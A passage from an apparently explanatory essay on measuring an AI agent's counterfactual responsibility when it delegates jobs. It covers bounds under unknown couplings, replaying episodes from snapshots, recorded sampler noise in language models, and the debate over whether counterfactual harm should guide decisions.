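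This widening affects judgements about a particular episode much more than it affects expected responsibility. Before the agent delegates a two-stage job, its expected but-for responsibility is the probability that it would complete both stages, 0.81, minus the probability that it and the contractor would each complete both. The chance that the agent and the contractor would both succeed at a given stage is between 0.7 and 0.8. Squaring these bounds and subtracting the results from 0.81 gives an expected responsibility between 0.17 and 0.32. For ten stages, the range narrows to between 0.24 and 0.32.

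More generally, an agent can treat a whole policy as one action and run a randomised trial of complete episodes. The earlier limit on the width then applies, however many steps an episode has. For the two-stage job, such a trial gives a range of 0.17 to 0.36. The tighter figure of 0.32 holds only if the noise is independent between stages. A corrupted file that spoils several stages would break this independence, unless the model's state recorded the corruption.

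### When the observed path stops being informative

An alternative course of action may soon lead to states that the real episode never came near. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies how much the observed path still affects the counterfactual path after the two separate. Requiring some influence at every step can be too strict, and in one of the paper's examples it leaves only the observed path and a single alternative. The paper therefore also considers requiring influence at least once within the next k steps.

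Methods differ greatly in how they handle an observation that has lost its influence on the counterfactual. Suppose the observed and counterfactual transitions each have probability 0.5, but the counterfactual one leads to a state that the observed action could never have reached. If the two state-action pairs share no possible next state, the Gumbel-max model treats the observation as irrelevant and returns the ordinary forecast of 0.5. The bounds run from 0 to 1, and the two added assumptions do not narrow them, because they restrict only outcomes that were possible under the observed action. Compared with the bounds, the Gumbel-max model's single number therefore looks most precise when the observation and the assumptions contribute least.

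### Results in simulated environments

Lally and colleagues tested their method on two versions of a grid-navigation task, a frozen-lake task, an aircraft task and simulated sepsis treatment. The two added assumptions narrowed the bounds only modestly. The average width fell from 0.646 to 0.552 in the more random grid, from 0.100 to 0.082 in the more predictable one, and from 0.140 to 0.138 in the sepsis task. These averages exclude transitions with an upper bound of zero, so they may understate how much stability rules out.

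The bounds also yield a cautious policy, which maximises the worst-case value across all the counterfactual models they allow. In the sepsis task, its worst-case value averaged 1,660 over 100 observed episodes, compared with −85 for a policy derived from the Gumbel-max model. In the more random grid, the figures were −81 and −230. The cautious policy was bound to do at least as well on this measure, because it was chosen to maximise it, but the size of the gap shows how much an agent could lose by relying on one coupling.

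Another test checked whether the counterfactual results, averaged over many observed episodes, matched the true average result of the alternative policy. Both methods passed, but so would any coupling consistent with the transition probabilities, because averaging over all episodes turns the counterfactual question back into a rung-two question. An agent that validates its counterfactual model this way is therefore checking its transition probabilities but not the coupling.

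### Adding the uncertainty of a learned model

The bounds above assume the transition probabilities are known exactly, which is not the case for an agent with a learned world model. In a follow-up paper, Lally and colleagues extended the bounds to models in which each transition probability is known only to lie in an interval. The new bounds hold for every set of transition probabilities within the intervals and, for each set, every causal model that satisfies the two assumptions.

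Suppose the agent knows only that the contractor fails on 28 to 32 percent of jobs, and that it would itself succeed on 78 to 82 percent. Without the two assumptions, the lowest possible probability of necessity after a delegated failure is (0.78 − 0.72) / 0.28, or about 0.21, compared with 0.33 when the rates were exact.

If the causal assumptions hold and the intervals contain the true transition probabilities with 90 percent confidence, the counterfactual bounds contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90 percent confidence. The bounds are as tight as possible in most cases. In the rest, a quick formula gives a valid lower bound that may be lower than necessary.

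An experiment on the predictable grid separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The table shows bounds on the value of an alternative policy, averaged over 100 observed episodes. The policy's true average value was 333.

| Episodes used to learn the model | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
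| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

More data can remove at most 77 of the 215 points of width in the first row, because the other 138 come from the unknown coupling.

The same paper looks for the smallest number of changed actions that would have guaranteed a given expected result. This resembles finding which actions caused a failure. In one grid episode, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept most counterfactual paths out of the fire, but none of them would have reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60 percent would have reached it. So the number of actions that count as mistakes depends on the outcome used for comparison. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were needed. An investigator relying on it could conclude that one changed action would have been enough when two were needed to guarantee the result.

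### Other agents' responses

The same difficulty arises when the environment is perfectly predictable but another agent is not. Suppose the agent can send a contractor a short brief or a detailed one. The contractor asks for a missing password on 40 percent of jobs after a short brief and 60 percent after a detailed one. The job succeeds if the contractor asks and fails otherwise. The failure rates are therefore 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent's expected but-for responsibility for sending a short brief is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The only uncertainty is how often the contractor would ask after a detailed brief but not after a short one on the same job, which the two rates don't determine.

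In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study processes in which several agents act and each may see only part of the state. They model each agent's choice as a function of its information and some noise, and model the environment in the same way. Their definitions of causes and responsibility assume that both the functions and the noise in the episode are known, although knowing the process and the agents' policies is not enough to determine either. Their experiments use the Gumbel-max model.

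Even with complete knowledge, an investigator must decide whether other agents would have reacted if the agent had acted differently. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we assume the assassin would still have poisoned the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim, so an influential definition of causation by Halpern and Pearl counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. Triantafyllou and colleagues reject this conclusion because the assassin would have switched drinks, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

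An agent that delegates faces the same choice of whether to hold later actions fixed. Suppose it gives a contractor poor instructions, but the contractor would have made an equivalent mistake after good ones. The agent's responsibility may be high if the contractor's later actions are held fixed, but low if they can change with the instructions. The but-for version used so far lets them change.

In another example, an assassin poisons a victim's water at the first opportunity and would have done so at the second if the water had still been clean. Changing the first action alone would not have saved the victim, so Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/2. It would be 1 if the assassin had planned only one attempt, which means that being more determined to kill lowers his responsibility under this measure. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a family of measures that gives 1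 in both cases, because an agent's own further misdeeds do not reduce its responsibility.

They tested the definitions on a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes, with 50 games for each of five hand sizes. When the two agents on a team had 12 actions between them, the but-for definition wrongly treated at least three of those actions as causes in most games, even though the agent would have been choosing with different information in the counterfactual. Halpern and Pearl's definition misclassified at least two. Correcting these and related errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 percent in total, depending on the measure. So the choice of definition can greatly affect the agents' degrees of responsibility even after an assumption has settled the coupling.

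Triantafyllou and colleagues later examined how much of an action's effect passes through other agents. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) shows that this quantity is not identified if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. Calculating it requires the chosen agents to respond as if the action had been different while the action itself stays the same, and no ordinary experiment combines both in one episode.

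The paper makes the counterfactual version of the effect identifiable by assuming noise monotonicity, which means that each variable's values can be ordered so that the value never falls as the noise rises. When success and failure are the only outcomes, this reduces to monotonicity, which gives the lowest but-for responsibility that the failure rates allow. When there are several unordered states, someone has to choose the order, and in the earlier simulator with four outcomes, a different order could change the counterfactual.

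*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses such effects to divide an action's total counterfactual effect into a part that works through later agents' actions and a part that works through the state of the environment, then divides the first part among the individual agents. When a contractor is badly briefed, this could separate the damage the brief did directly from the damage done by the contractor's reaction. Both parts depend on the assumed coupling.

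### Sharing responsibility by comparing strategies

Mu and Najib's framework avoids the coupling. Their measure, "counterfactual responsibility", starts from the agents' strategies, which give the probability of each action in each state. For any group of agents, they calculate how likely the bad outcome would be if the group kept to its strategies while everyone else tried to prevent it. They then use the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Each agent's share is the amount it adds to that probability when it joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join.

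In their example, two vehicles approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Braking would have failed to stop vehicle 1 with probability 0.2 and vehicle 2 with probability 0.6.

| Who keeps to the strategy of not braking | Lowest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Vehicle 1 only | 0.6 |
| Vehicle 2 only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Vehicle 1 adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 to the probability of a crash if it joins first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it joins second, so its responsibility is the average, 0.64. Vehicle 2's responsibility is 0.24. Vehicle 1 bears more because its brakes were more likely to work. Together they add up to 0.88, the amount by which the vehicles' strategies raised the probability of a crash above the lowest achievable level.

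This calculation uses only probabilities of outcomes under sets of strategies, so the measure is on rung two. It uses no evidence about how a particular crash happened, although Mu and Najib describe it as retrospective. With only one agent, it reduces to interventional blameworthiness. For delegation, it gives 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 under both the original and the alternative table of job kinds.

An agent can therefore calculate the measure from a sufficiently accurate learned model, and Mu and Najib show how to use it in planning. They give each agent a utility that combines reward with responsibility, and compute Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. The measure's drawback is that failures an agent prevents offset failures it causes, as in interventional blameworthiness.

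### Fresh randomness or the original noise

Many tools for explaining failures change one decision and rerun the rest of the episode. If they draw new random numbers after that decision, the result is a forecast for similar episodes. A counterfactual about the original episode must keep the noise that the episode revealed.

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) presents a tool that measures how much each agent contributes to a team's result. The background section describes abduction, action and prediction, but the method has no abduction step. The method replaces one agent's actions with those of a baseline policy, which was random in the experiments, and uses a learned model to simulate how the others respond. It repeats this five times and subtracts the average result from the actual one. Weinberg calls the score an average treatment effect, which is a rung-two quantity. An optional step uses Shapley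 values but adds no abduction.

Scoring individual episodes this way can mislead. If the agent's own failure rate is 0.2, the score for delegating would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for a job that failed and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for one that succeeded. The average over all delegated jobs is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.1, which correctly measures interventional blameworthiness. But under the original table, the probability that delegation made the difference to a particular failed job is two thirds, not 0.8.

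In MACIE's experiments with a two-predator pursuit game, replacing the first predator's strategy with random moves raised the average score from 0 to 8.33, so the strategy was worse on average than moving at random. The change in the average does not show in which hunts the first predator changed the outcome. Weinberg also reports that the scores' standard deviation across random seeds was below 0.05, but as with the replayed simulator, this low variation shows only that the result is repeatable.

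Tools for agents built on language models often work similarly. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that delete or replace one event and rerun the rest of the episode. One method, CausalFlow, replaces a suspect step and checks whether failure turns into success. If the rest of the episode is random, a single success after the change is weak evidence that the step caused the failure. If everything about a failed delegated job were redrawn, delegating it again would succeed 70 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if the agent did the job itself. Rerunning the episode with the original step as a control would show how little the change contributed.

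In practice, a rerun rarely redraws everything. C3, another method in the survey, fixes the interaction history before the decision and then samples alternative messages or actions for one agent. If the rerun also restores the same files, a corrupted file stays corrupted, so that part of the coupling carries over from the original episode. Randomness that enters after the decision carries over only if someone has recorded it and can replay it.

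## Experiments and recorded randomness that reveal counterfactuals

A better design can keep some information that an ordinary randomized trial discards. Experimenters can record what the agent was about to do before the coin flip overrode it. In software, they can sometimes restore the starting conditions and rerun the same job with the other action. Both methods produce data on rung-three (counterfactual) questions, which researchers had generally thought no experiment could supply.

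### Recording an inclination before overriding it

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) explains the first method with an invented casino. Each gambler is drawn to one of two slot machines, and which one depends only on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The gamblers don't know this, but the casino does, and it programs each machine to pay less to the gamblers who are drawn to it.

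Gamblers who choose between two machines themselves win 15 percent of the time on either one. When inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random, they win 30 percent of the time, again on either machine. Neither result gives any reason to prefer one machine.

Suppose the experimenter stops each gambler who is about to play, notes which machine they chose, and then flips a coin to decide which machine they will use.

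| Machine the gambler was about to play | Win rate on machine 1 | Win rate on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 45% |
| 2 | 45% | 15% |

The 45 percent in the first row is a rung-three quantity because it is the win rate on machine 2 among people who would have played machine 1. The experimenter can measure it even though each gambler played only once, because a gambler's inclination forms before the play. The experimenter can therefore observe the inclination and still choose the machine.

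The table also shows that a player can win more often by doing the opposite of what they feel like doing. In simulations of 1,000 plays, Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning which option wins most often, fell about 150 wins short of the best possible play. It fell 11 short when it treated the player's inclination as another observed variable, and about 1 short when it also used the win rates from ordinary play.

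When the agent has only two actions, a log and an ordinary trial are enough to determine such quantities, as in the earlier calculation that the agent would have failed at a quarter of the jobs it ordinarily delegates. That calculation doesn't work with three actions. Suppose the agent is inclined to give 40 percent of jobs to one contractor and 40 percent to another, and to keep the remaining 20 percent, at which it never fails. In a trial where it does every job itself, it fails at 20 percent of them. Its failure rates on the two groups it would have delegated must add up to 50 percent, but either rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent. A trial that also records the agent's inclinations measures each rate directly.

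A software agent can compute its choice, save it, and then let a coin flip determine its action. But the saved choice must be the one it would have carried out without the coin flip. An agent that knows its action will be random might skip its usual check for passwords, and its saved choice would then contain less information about the job. The saved choice also adds no information if it depends only on information that the world model already has.

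In a job with several stages, the experimenter has to record the decision-maker's inclination at every stage. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) notes that ordinary sequential trials do not record what the decision-maker would have chosen after the earlier interventions, so they cannot in general identify outcomes for people with a particular inclination.

### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

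*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) works out the limits of such methods. It calls a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical steps produces independent samples from it in every model that fits a given causal graph. Its central assumption is that a case can go through each causal mechanism only once. For example, a patient who takes a drug and then an antidote may have developed a tolerance in between, and would then no longer be the same case.

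Besides measuring variables and randomising them as usual, an experimenter may be able to change what one mechanism receives without changing the original variable. Suppose an auditor suspects that an automated system issues speeding tickets partly because of a car's colour. The auditor edits footage of a blue car to make it look red, because repainting the car could also change how people drive it. The edited footage shows how the system would treat a red car driven exactly as the blue one was, provided the system gets all its information about colour from the edited pixels.

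The same technique can reveal two different outcomes under two different conditions. In another example, one model screens college applicants for admission and another screens them for a scholarship. The college can send both models the same application, but with a different name on each copy to suggest a different race. It then learns the admission decision under one name and the scholarship decision under the other, for the same applicant. In simulations, about half the classifiers trained with ordinary interventional fairness measures showed more than 5 percent discrimination on the counterfactual measure, while classifiers trained directly on the counterfactual measure nearly always passed.

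Raghavan and Bareinboim's algorithm takes a counterfactual distribution, a causal graph and a list of available interventions. It works through the variables from causes to effects and records what input each mechanism must receive for each part of the counterfactual. If two parts require the same mechanism to receive different inputs, the algorithm reports failure. Otherwise it carries out the interventions and returns a sample. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that it succeeds exactly when the distribution is realizable.

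Applied to delegation, the test gives these results:

| Quantities wanted for the same job | What the experimenter would need | Realizable? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's inclination and F_b | A recorded inclination and one run under b | Yes |
| F_a and F_b | Two runs of the same job | No |
| The inclination, the result of following it, and F_b | Two runs whenever the agent is inclined to a | No |

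The pair of outcomes that determines P(F_a = 1, F_b = 0) cannot be sampled (second row), and neither can the pair that determines the probability of necessity (third row). Better equipment would not help, because a single mechanism produces the result F and can act on each job only once.

*Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that if experiments could not sample a counterfactual quantity even in principle, no causal graph makes it identifiable from the distributions they can sample, even when several are combined. The theorem assumes that all probabilities are positive and adds no assumptions about the form of the equations, so it allows exceptions such as the dispatcher who never has a failure.

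An experimenter may be unable to obtain even a realizable quantity. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) therefore requires a list of the available experimental capabilities before treating a counterfactual action as an option.

### Better decisions and narrower bounds

Recorded inclinations can improve decisions even though they do not reveal the coupling. *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes a hypothetical drug court where a judge assigns offenders to counselling or peer support. Under the judge's choices, 75 percent of high-risk offenders avoid reoffending, but only 25 percent of low-risk offenders do. In a randomised trial, 60 percent of each group avoid reoffending under the better treatment. The best policy is to follow the judge's inclination for high-risk offenders and give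 low-risk offenders the other treatment, which raises the overall success rate to 75 percent. Following the judge for high-risk offenders and the trial for low-risk offenders would achieve only 63 percent.

Sometimes an agent can also try out part of an action before committing to it. In another invented example, a social media user wants to stay within a daily time limit and chooses each evening between a phone and a computer. She succeeds on 65 percent of days if she follows her inclination, 70 percent if she chooses at random, and 75 percent if she takes her inclination into account. If she first logs in on one device to see which advertisements appear, and then decides which device to use, she succeeds on 80 percent of days. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that a strategy of this form is the best realizable one for a broad class of one-step decisions.

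These strategies raise the average success rate, so an agent could follow the best one without knowing its expected but-for responsibility. But recorded inclinations narrow the range of possible values for that responsibility. They divide jobs into groups, and the action cannot affect which group a job belongs to, as Mueller and colleagues require.

Suppose the first of the two contractors fails at 40 percent of the jobs the agent was inclined to give it. Without recorded inclinations, the agent's own failure rate on these jobs could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 1. If a trial with recorded inclinations puts the agent's rate at 0.1, the agent would have avoided at least 30 of every 40 failures by doing the jobs itself, and the probability of necessity is between 0.75 and 1. Expected but-for responsibility for delegating one of these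 jobs is then between 0.3 and 0.4.

The 2026 paper gives the general formula behind this calculation and an example in which narrower bounds settle a decision. An addiction programme can offer counselling to each participant, and the benefit depends on how that person would respond with and without it. Across the whole population, the average benefit of counselling lies between −1.3 and 1.6, so the programme can't tell whether to offer it. The average benefit is between 5.7 and 11.6 for people who would not ordinarily receive counselling, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those who would. The programme should therefore reverse its usual assignments. Because there are only two options, a log and an ordinary trial could supply the same group averages, but the programme can act on them only if it knows what each new participant would ordinarily have received.

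### Running the same job twice

Software can be an exception to the rule that a case goes through each mechanism only once. If a job runs entirely inside a virtual machine, an engineer can save a snapshot just before the decision, let the agent delegate and record the result, then restore the snapshot and make the agent do the job itself. The engineer then has both F_a and F_b for the same job.

With such pairs, the agent can estimate the coupling by counting. Out of 300 randomly chosen jobs, about 60 would fail only under delegation if the original table of job kinds is correct, and about 30 if the alternative is. Those 300 pairs are nearly always enough to tell the tables apart, which ten million ordinary randomised jobs could not do. The agent can then apply the estimate to later jobs from the same population without replaying them.

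*Computational Identifiability* (2026) reports a related result for trained estimators. They could learn a treatment's average effect on similar cases from ordinary data, but they learned its effect on individual cases only when the data included the same case both with and without the treatment.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) compares replaying an episode with inferring a counterfactual from observed behavior. An agent collects a red pill when the left gate is open, and the analyst asks what it would have done had the right gate been open. With access to the internals of the agent and its environment, the analyst can reset the episode and observe what the agent does with the right gate open. Otherwise, the analyst has to infer the agent's preference from its first choice. In the example, the inferred probability that it prefers red is 0.996. That inference depends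 on prior knowledge of how similar agents behave.

For the second run to count as the same case, the engineer must restore everything that affects the result and does not depend on the action. This includes files, permissions, software versions, the system clock and queued messages. It also includes the contractor's memory, since a contractor that remembers the first attempt may do better on the second. The engineer must let anything that follows from the action change.

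No snapshot includes everything that affects a run. Between runs, other people may edit a shared document, a network may slow down, or a website may change its prices. The first run can also change the world for the second. For example, an email stays sent, and a payment service may reject the second request as a duplicate.

These leftovers can create false responsibility. Suppose jobs fail only because of random network outages, which ruin 5 percent of runs, and any outage that ruins a job would have ruined it under either action. Delegation then never changes the outcome. But if a replay draws outages independently for each run, delegation will appear to cause failure in 0.05 × 0.95, or about 4.8 percent, of pairs.

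The engineer can bound the size of this problem by running the same action twice from the same snapshot and counting how often the results disagree. If a job fails under b with probability p after a given snapshot, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The coupling of the remaining randomness can change expected but-for responsibility by at most the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is never more than 2p(1 − p). This inequality still holds after averaging over snapshots. So if two runs under b disagree 1 percent of the time, the share of pairs in which only delegation fails is within 0.01 of the true value, apart from sampling error. In the outage example, the runs would disagree 9.5 percent of the time, so an estimate of 4.8 percent could be entirely spurious.

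Repeated runs in a sandbox can all give the same result and still not show what would happen in the live system if the sandbox differs from it. For example, a sandbox with no other users will never reproduce a failure that occurs when two people edit the same file.

### Language models with recorded randomness

Many agents and contractors are language models, which add their own randomness. At each step, a neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Separate code, called the sampler, then uses random numbers to pick one. Unlike the noise in a learned simulator, these numbers helped produce the actual behaviour, and an engineer can record them.

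Chatzi, Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use such records to work out what a model would have written if an earlier part of its text had been different. They save the state of the random number generator at each token, change the text at one point, and generate the rest again with the original noise. As with a replayed simulator, restarting from the same seed is not enough, because the altered input may contain a different number of tokens. Saving the generator's state takes far less memory than saving a noise value for every token in the model's vocabulary.

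In one test, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and ends up alone. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve. The story diverged after a few words with fresh noise and stayed the same for longer with the original noise, but even then Maeve ended up reunited with her lost love. Across 4,000 altered outputs from two small models, the text was consistently closer to the original when the noise was reused. This shows that the method preserves similarity, but the correct counterfactual was not independently recorded, so the outputs could not be checked against it.

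The method can also reveal effects that don't show up in averages. One of the models generated census records in which men and women had the same median income. When Chatzi and colleagues changed the sex in each record and reused the noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

If nobody saved the noise, an investigator can try to infer it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) assumes a Gumbel-max sampler and draws noise values consistent with the observed text. This is the abduction step again, and many noise values generally fit the same text.

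Reusing noise token by token can mislead when a token's meaning changes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this method always makes the original token more likely. Suppose an agent chose "B" from a menu, and an investigator asks what it would have chosen if the menu had been in a different order. The method favours "B" again, even though "B" may now stand for a different action.

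### Same behaviour, different samplers

A more basic objection is that two samplers can give every token the same probability and still produce different counterfactuals, as Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge. The earlier example of the short and detailed briefs, where the job succeeds only if the contractor asks for a missing password, shows how this affects responsibility. Suppose the contractor's first word is "ask", "start" or "wait", with these probabilities:

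| Brief | Ask | Start | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Detailed | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

A common sampler gives each word its own interval between 0 and 1, like the earlier simulator with four outcomes. The order of the intervals doesn't affect how often the contractor says each word, but it does affect the agent's expected but-for responsibility for sending a short brief:

| Sampler | Fails after a short brief but would succeed after a detailed one | Probability of necessity |
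|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| Intervals in the order ask, start, wait | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| Intervals in the order start, ask, wait | 0.3 | 1/2 |
| Fresh noise for each brief | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.6 |

An agent with a limit of 0.25 could send the short brief under the first two samplers but not under the others. No test of the contractor's behaviour would reveal which sampler it uses.

The counterfactual need not be a guess if the log comes from the sampler that actually ran, because someone can read that program and see how the contractor really works. It is still a guess if an investigator assumes a Gumbel-max sampler afterwards. Even with the right code, it may be unclear which noise to reuse. A server that handles many requests at once may draw its random numbers from a shared sequence, so a longer brief could have changed every number the contractor received.

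Another reply is to choose the sampler for its properties. Chatzi and colleagues prefer Gumbel-max because it satisfies counterfactual stability. In their comparison, Gumbel-max kept the text closest to the original, followed by a sampler based on intervals and then by fresh noise. But they cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that stability must be justified separately for each application. Common settings that restrict the sampler to the most likely tokens also remove the guarantee of stability.

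One could instead decide that the random numbers should not matter. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, in which the three rungs coincide, supports treating what the contractor would have written as a new sample. Responsibility then no longer depends on the order in which a sampler lists words, but the agent can bear responsibility for a choice that made no difference. Suppose it chooses between two identical briefs, each of which leads to failure 60 percent of the time. With fresh noise, the probability that the first brief fails and the second would have succeeded is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, whereas reusing the noise makes it zero.

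## Choosing actions when expected responsibility is undetermined

Many agents cannot rerun a job from a snapshot, and their data only narrow expected responsibility to a range that contains the permitted limit. Suppose an agent has a limit of 0.15 on expected but-for responsibility, and its range for delegating is 0.1 to 0.3. It can decide whether to delegate by applying the limit to the top of the range. It can also switch to interventional blameworthiness, which the failure rates determine. Alternatively, someone can fix the coupling in advance, which reduces the range to one number.

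### Limiting the worst case

Under a worst-case limit, the agent may take an action only if the upper bound on the action's expected responsibility is within the limit. If the agent estimates the failure rates correctly, it stays within the limit whatever the true coupling is, so it doesn't need to assume one.

Richens and colleagues defend a softer version of this idea. Their agent has no fixed limit and instead maximises

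expected utility − λ × expected harm

where λ is the agent's harm aversion. The default action does no harm compared with itself, so another action beats it only if the gain in expected utility exceeds λ times the expected harm. That gain equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so the condition becomes

expected benefit > (1 + λ) × expected harm

With λ = 2, an action's expected benefit must be more than three times its expected harm.

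Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent that does not know the causal model use the upper bound on expected harm in place of the true value. True expected harm cannot exceed the bound, so any action that scores better than the default with the bound also scores better with the true value. The agent therefore never accepts a worse ratio of harm to benefit than its owner intended.

Limiting the upper bound on expected responsibility keeps an agent within the limit, but it can also forbid harmless actions that save lives. For example, consider two treatments that each cut deaths from 50 to 20 percent. The death rates allow an expected but-for responsibility of anywhere from 0 to 0.2 for each treatment, so a limit of 0.05 on the upper bound forbids both, even though treatment 1 harms nobody and is therefore within the limit. Among 1,000 patients, 500 then die instead of 200. The doctor's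 expected responsibility for those deaths is zero because giving no treatment is the default.

The penalty is less drastic than the fixed limit. If survival is worth 1, each treatment scores 0.8 − 0.2λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the doctor treats patients if λ is below 1.5. With the true harm figures, treatment 1 would beat no treatment at every λ, and treatment 2 would beat it at every λ below 3.

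One problem is that the upper bound often doesn't depend on the alternative. It is the smaller of p_a and 1 − p_b, so whenever the two failure rates add up to 1 or less, it equals p_a, the probability of the bad outcome. If a contractor fails 30 percent of jobs, the upper bound is 0.3 whether the agent would have failed none of those jobs or 70 percent of them. A limit of 0.05 would permit a treatment with a 20 percent death rate only if at least 95 percent of untreated patients would die.

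A worst-case limit can also rule out every action. Suppose neither action is a default, and the agent compares each with the other. The upper bound on expected responsibility is 0.3 for delegating and 0.2 for keeping the job, so a limit of 0.15 rules out both, even though keeping the job has an expected responsibility of only 0.1 under the original table of job kinds. The rule's designer has to exempt some action, and the agent will often fall back on it.

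*Offline Policy Evaluation and Learning with Harm Constraints* (Chaoge, Yang and colleagues, 2026) objects that worst-case limits can give up a lot of benefit to avoid harm that may not exist. It treats the limit as a budget for the whole population and allows policies that treat a person with some probability. With a budget of 0.05, a doctor could give treatment 1 to a quarter of patients, chosen by lottery, since 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. This would save 75 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 300 if everyone received the treatment.

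None of this matters much when the bad outcome is rare under the action, because the upper bound is then tiny too.

### Using interventional blameworthiness instead

Both treatments lower the death rate, so both have an interventional blameworthiness of zero, and a doctor who follows that measure may use either. Some statisticians defend leaving out counterfactuals, on principle as well as for convenience. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, points out that nobody can observe what would have happened under another action, and that conclusions may depend on assumptions about it that nobody can check. Dawid considers counterfactual arguments unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting the effects of actions.

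In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) apply this thinking to treatment decisions. They contrast counterfactual harm, where a treated patient does worse than they would have done untreated, with interventionist harm, where treatment worsens the average outcome among patients with the same relevant features. They say they are not promoting either approach, but raise several problems with the counterfactual one.

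The most serious problem is that putting extra weight λ on counterfactual harm generally leads to more deaths. Suppose a treatment saves 12 patients in every 100 and kills 5 who would have lived. A doctor with λ = 2 counts each death the treatment causes three times, so the harm (3 × 5 = 15) outweighs the 12 lives saved. The doctor therefore withholds the treatment, and 7 more patients in every 100 die.

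Another objection is that no one can check whether such a policy achieved its aim. A patient almost never learns what would have happened under the other choice, and Sarvet and Stensrud see no direct evidence that a definite answer exists. In their view, a regulator who bases policy on such answers imposes untestable metaphysical assumptions on everyone affected.

They also argue that medicine already works without the concept of counterfactual harm. If trials find two treatments equally good, a doctor who gives either one has met the standard of care, even though each may kill some patients whom the other would have saved. They read American malpractice law similarly. On one interpretation, a provider is liable only if it was certain at the time that the patient would die with the treatment and live without it, which death rates of 1 with the treatment and 0 without it would establish. This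 is much stricter than the more-probable-than-not standard Pearl describes, under which failure rates often don't determine the verdict.

### Whether counterfactual facts exist

In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (2000), Pearl replies to Dawid that counterfactuals have the same empirical content as scientific laws. For example, Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different. Physicists can test the law even though no one can pass two different currents through the resistor at the same moment.

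Pearl also argues that if conclusions about counterfactuals have no practical consequences, a wrong assumption does no damage, and if they do, those consequences can be used to test the assumption. The delegation case exposes a gap in this argument. An agent with a limit of 0.15 would delegate under the alternative table and refuse under the original one, so the coupling affects its decision. But if it delegates, 30 percent of jobs fail under either table, so the results cannot show whether it was right to delegate.

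Pearl's more concrete suggestion is to test the same subject repeatedly. When someone takes an aspirin and their headache goes away, he interprets the probability that the headache would have persisted without the aspirin as a prediction of how likely aspirin is to help that person next time. Researchers can follow people over many headaches and check whether those whom aspirin seemed to help once are more likely than average to benefit later.

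This works if whatever made the difference stays the same between occasions, as Pearl acknowledges. A missing password that affects every job from one client would persist, so the agent could detect its effect by alternating between delegating and keeping that client's jobs. A momentary network outage would not persist, and a patient who has died cannot take part in another trial.

Dawid also proposes a principle he calls Jeffreys's Law, that models which no observation can distinguish should lead to the same inferences. Applied to delegation, it would require an agent to treat the original and alternative tables the same way. Pearl accepts the principle as a restriction on which questions to ask of given data, but adds that a different experiment may distinguish models that past data could not. Snapshots distinguish the two tables in this way. Pearl's reply is little help to an agent when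 no such experiment is possible.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In *Author's response to comments on "Epidemiologic Measures and Policy Formulation"* (2005), the epidemiologist Sander Greenland calls Dawid a moderate whose methods are equivalent in form to counterfactuals. Greenland regards the difference as mostly one of labels and emphasis.

### A drug that looks the same for men and women

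Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that average effects leave out something patients care about. Suppose the death rate is 10 percent both with and without a drug. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10 percent of patients and kill another 10 percent. If it also relieves pain, everyone would want it in the first case. In the second, people with mild pain would not want it, but some people in unbearable pain might accept the risk for a chance of being saved.

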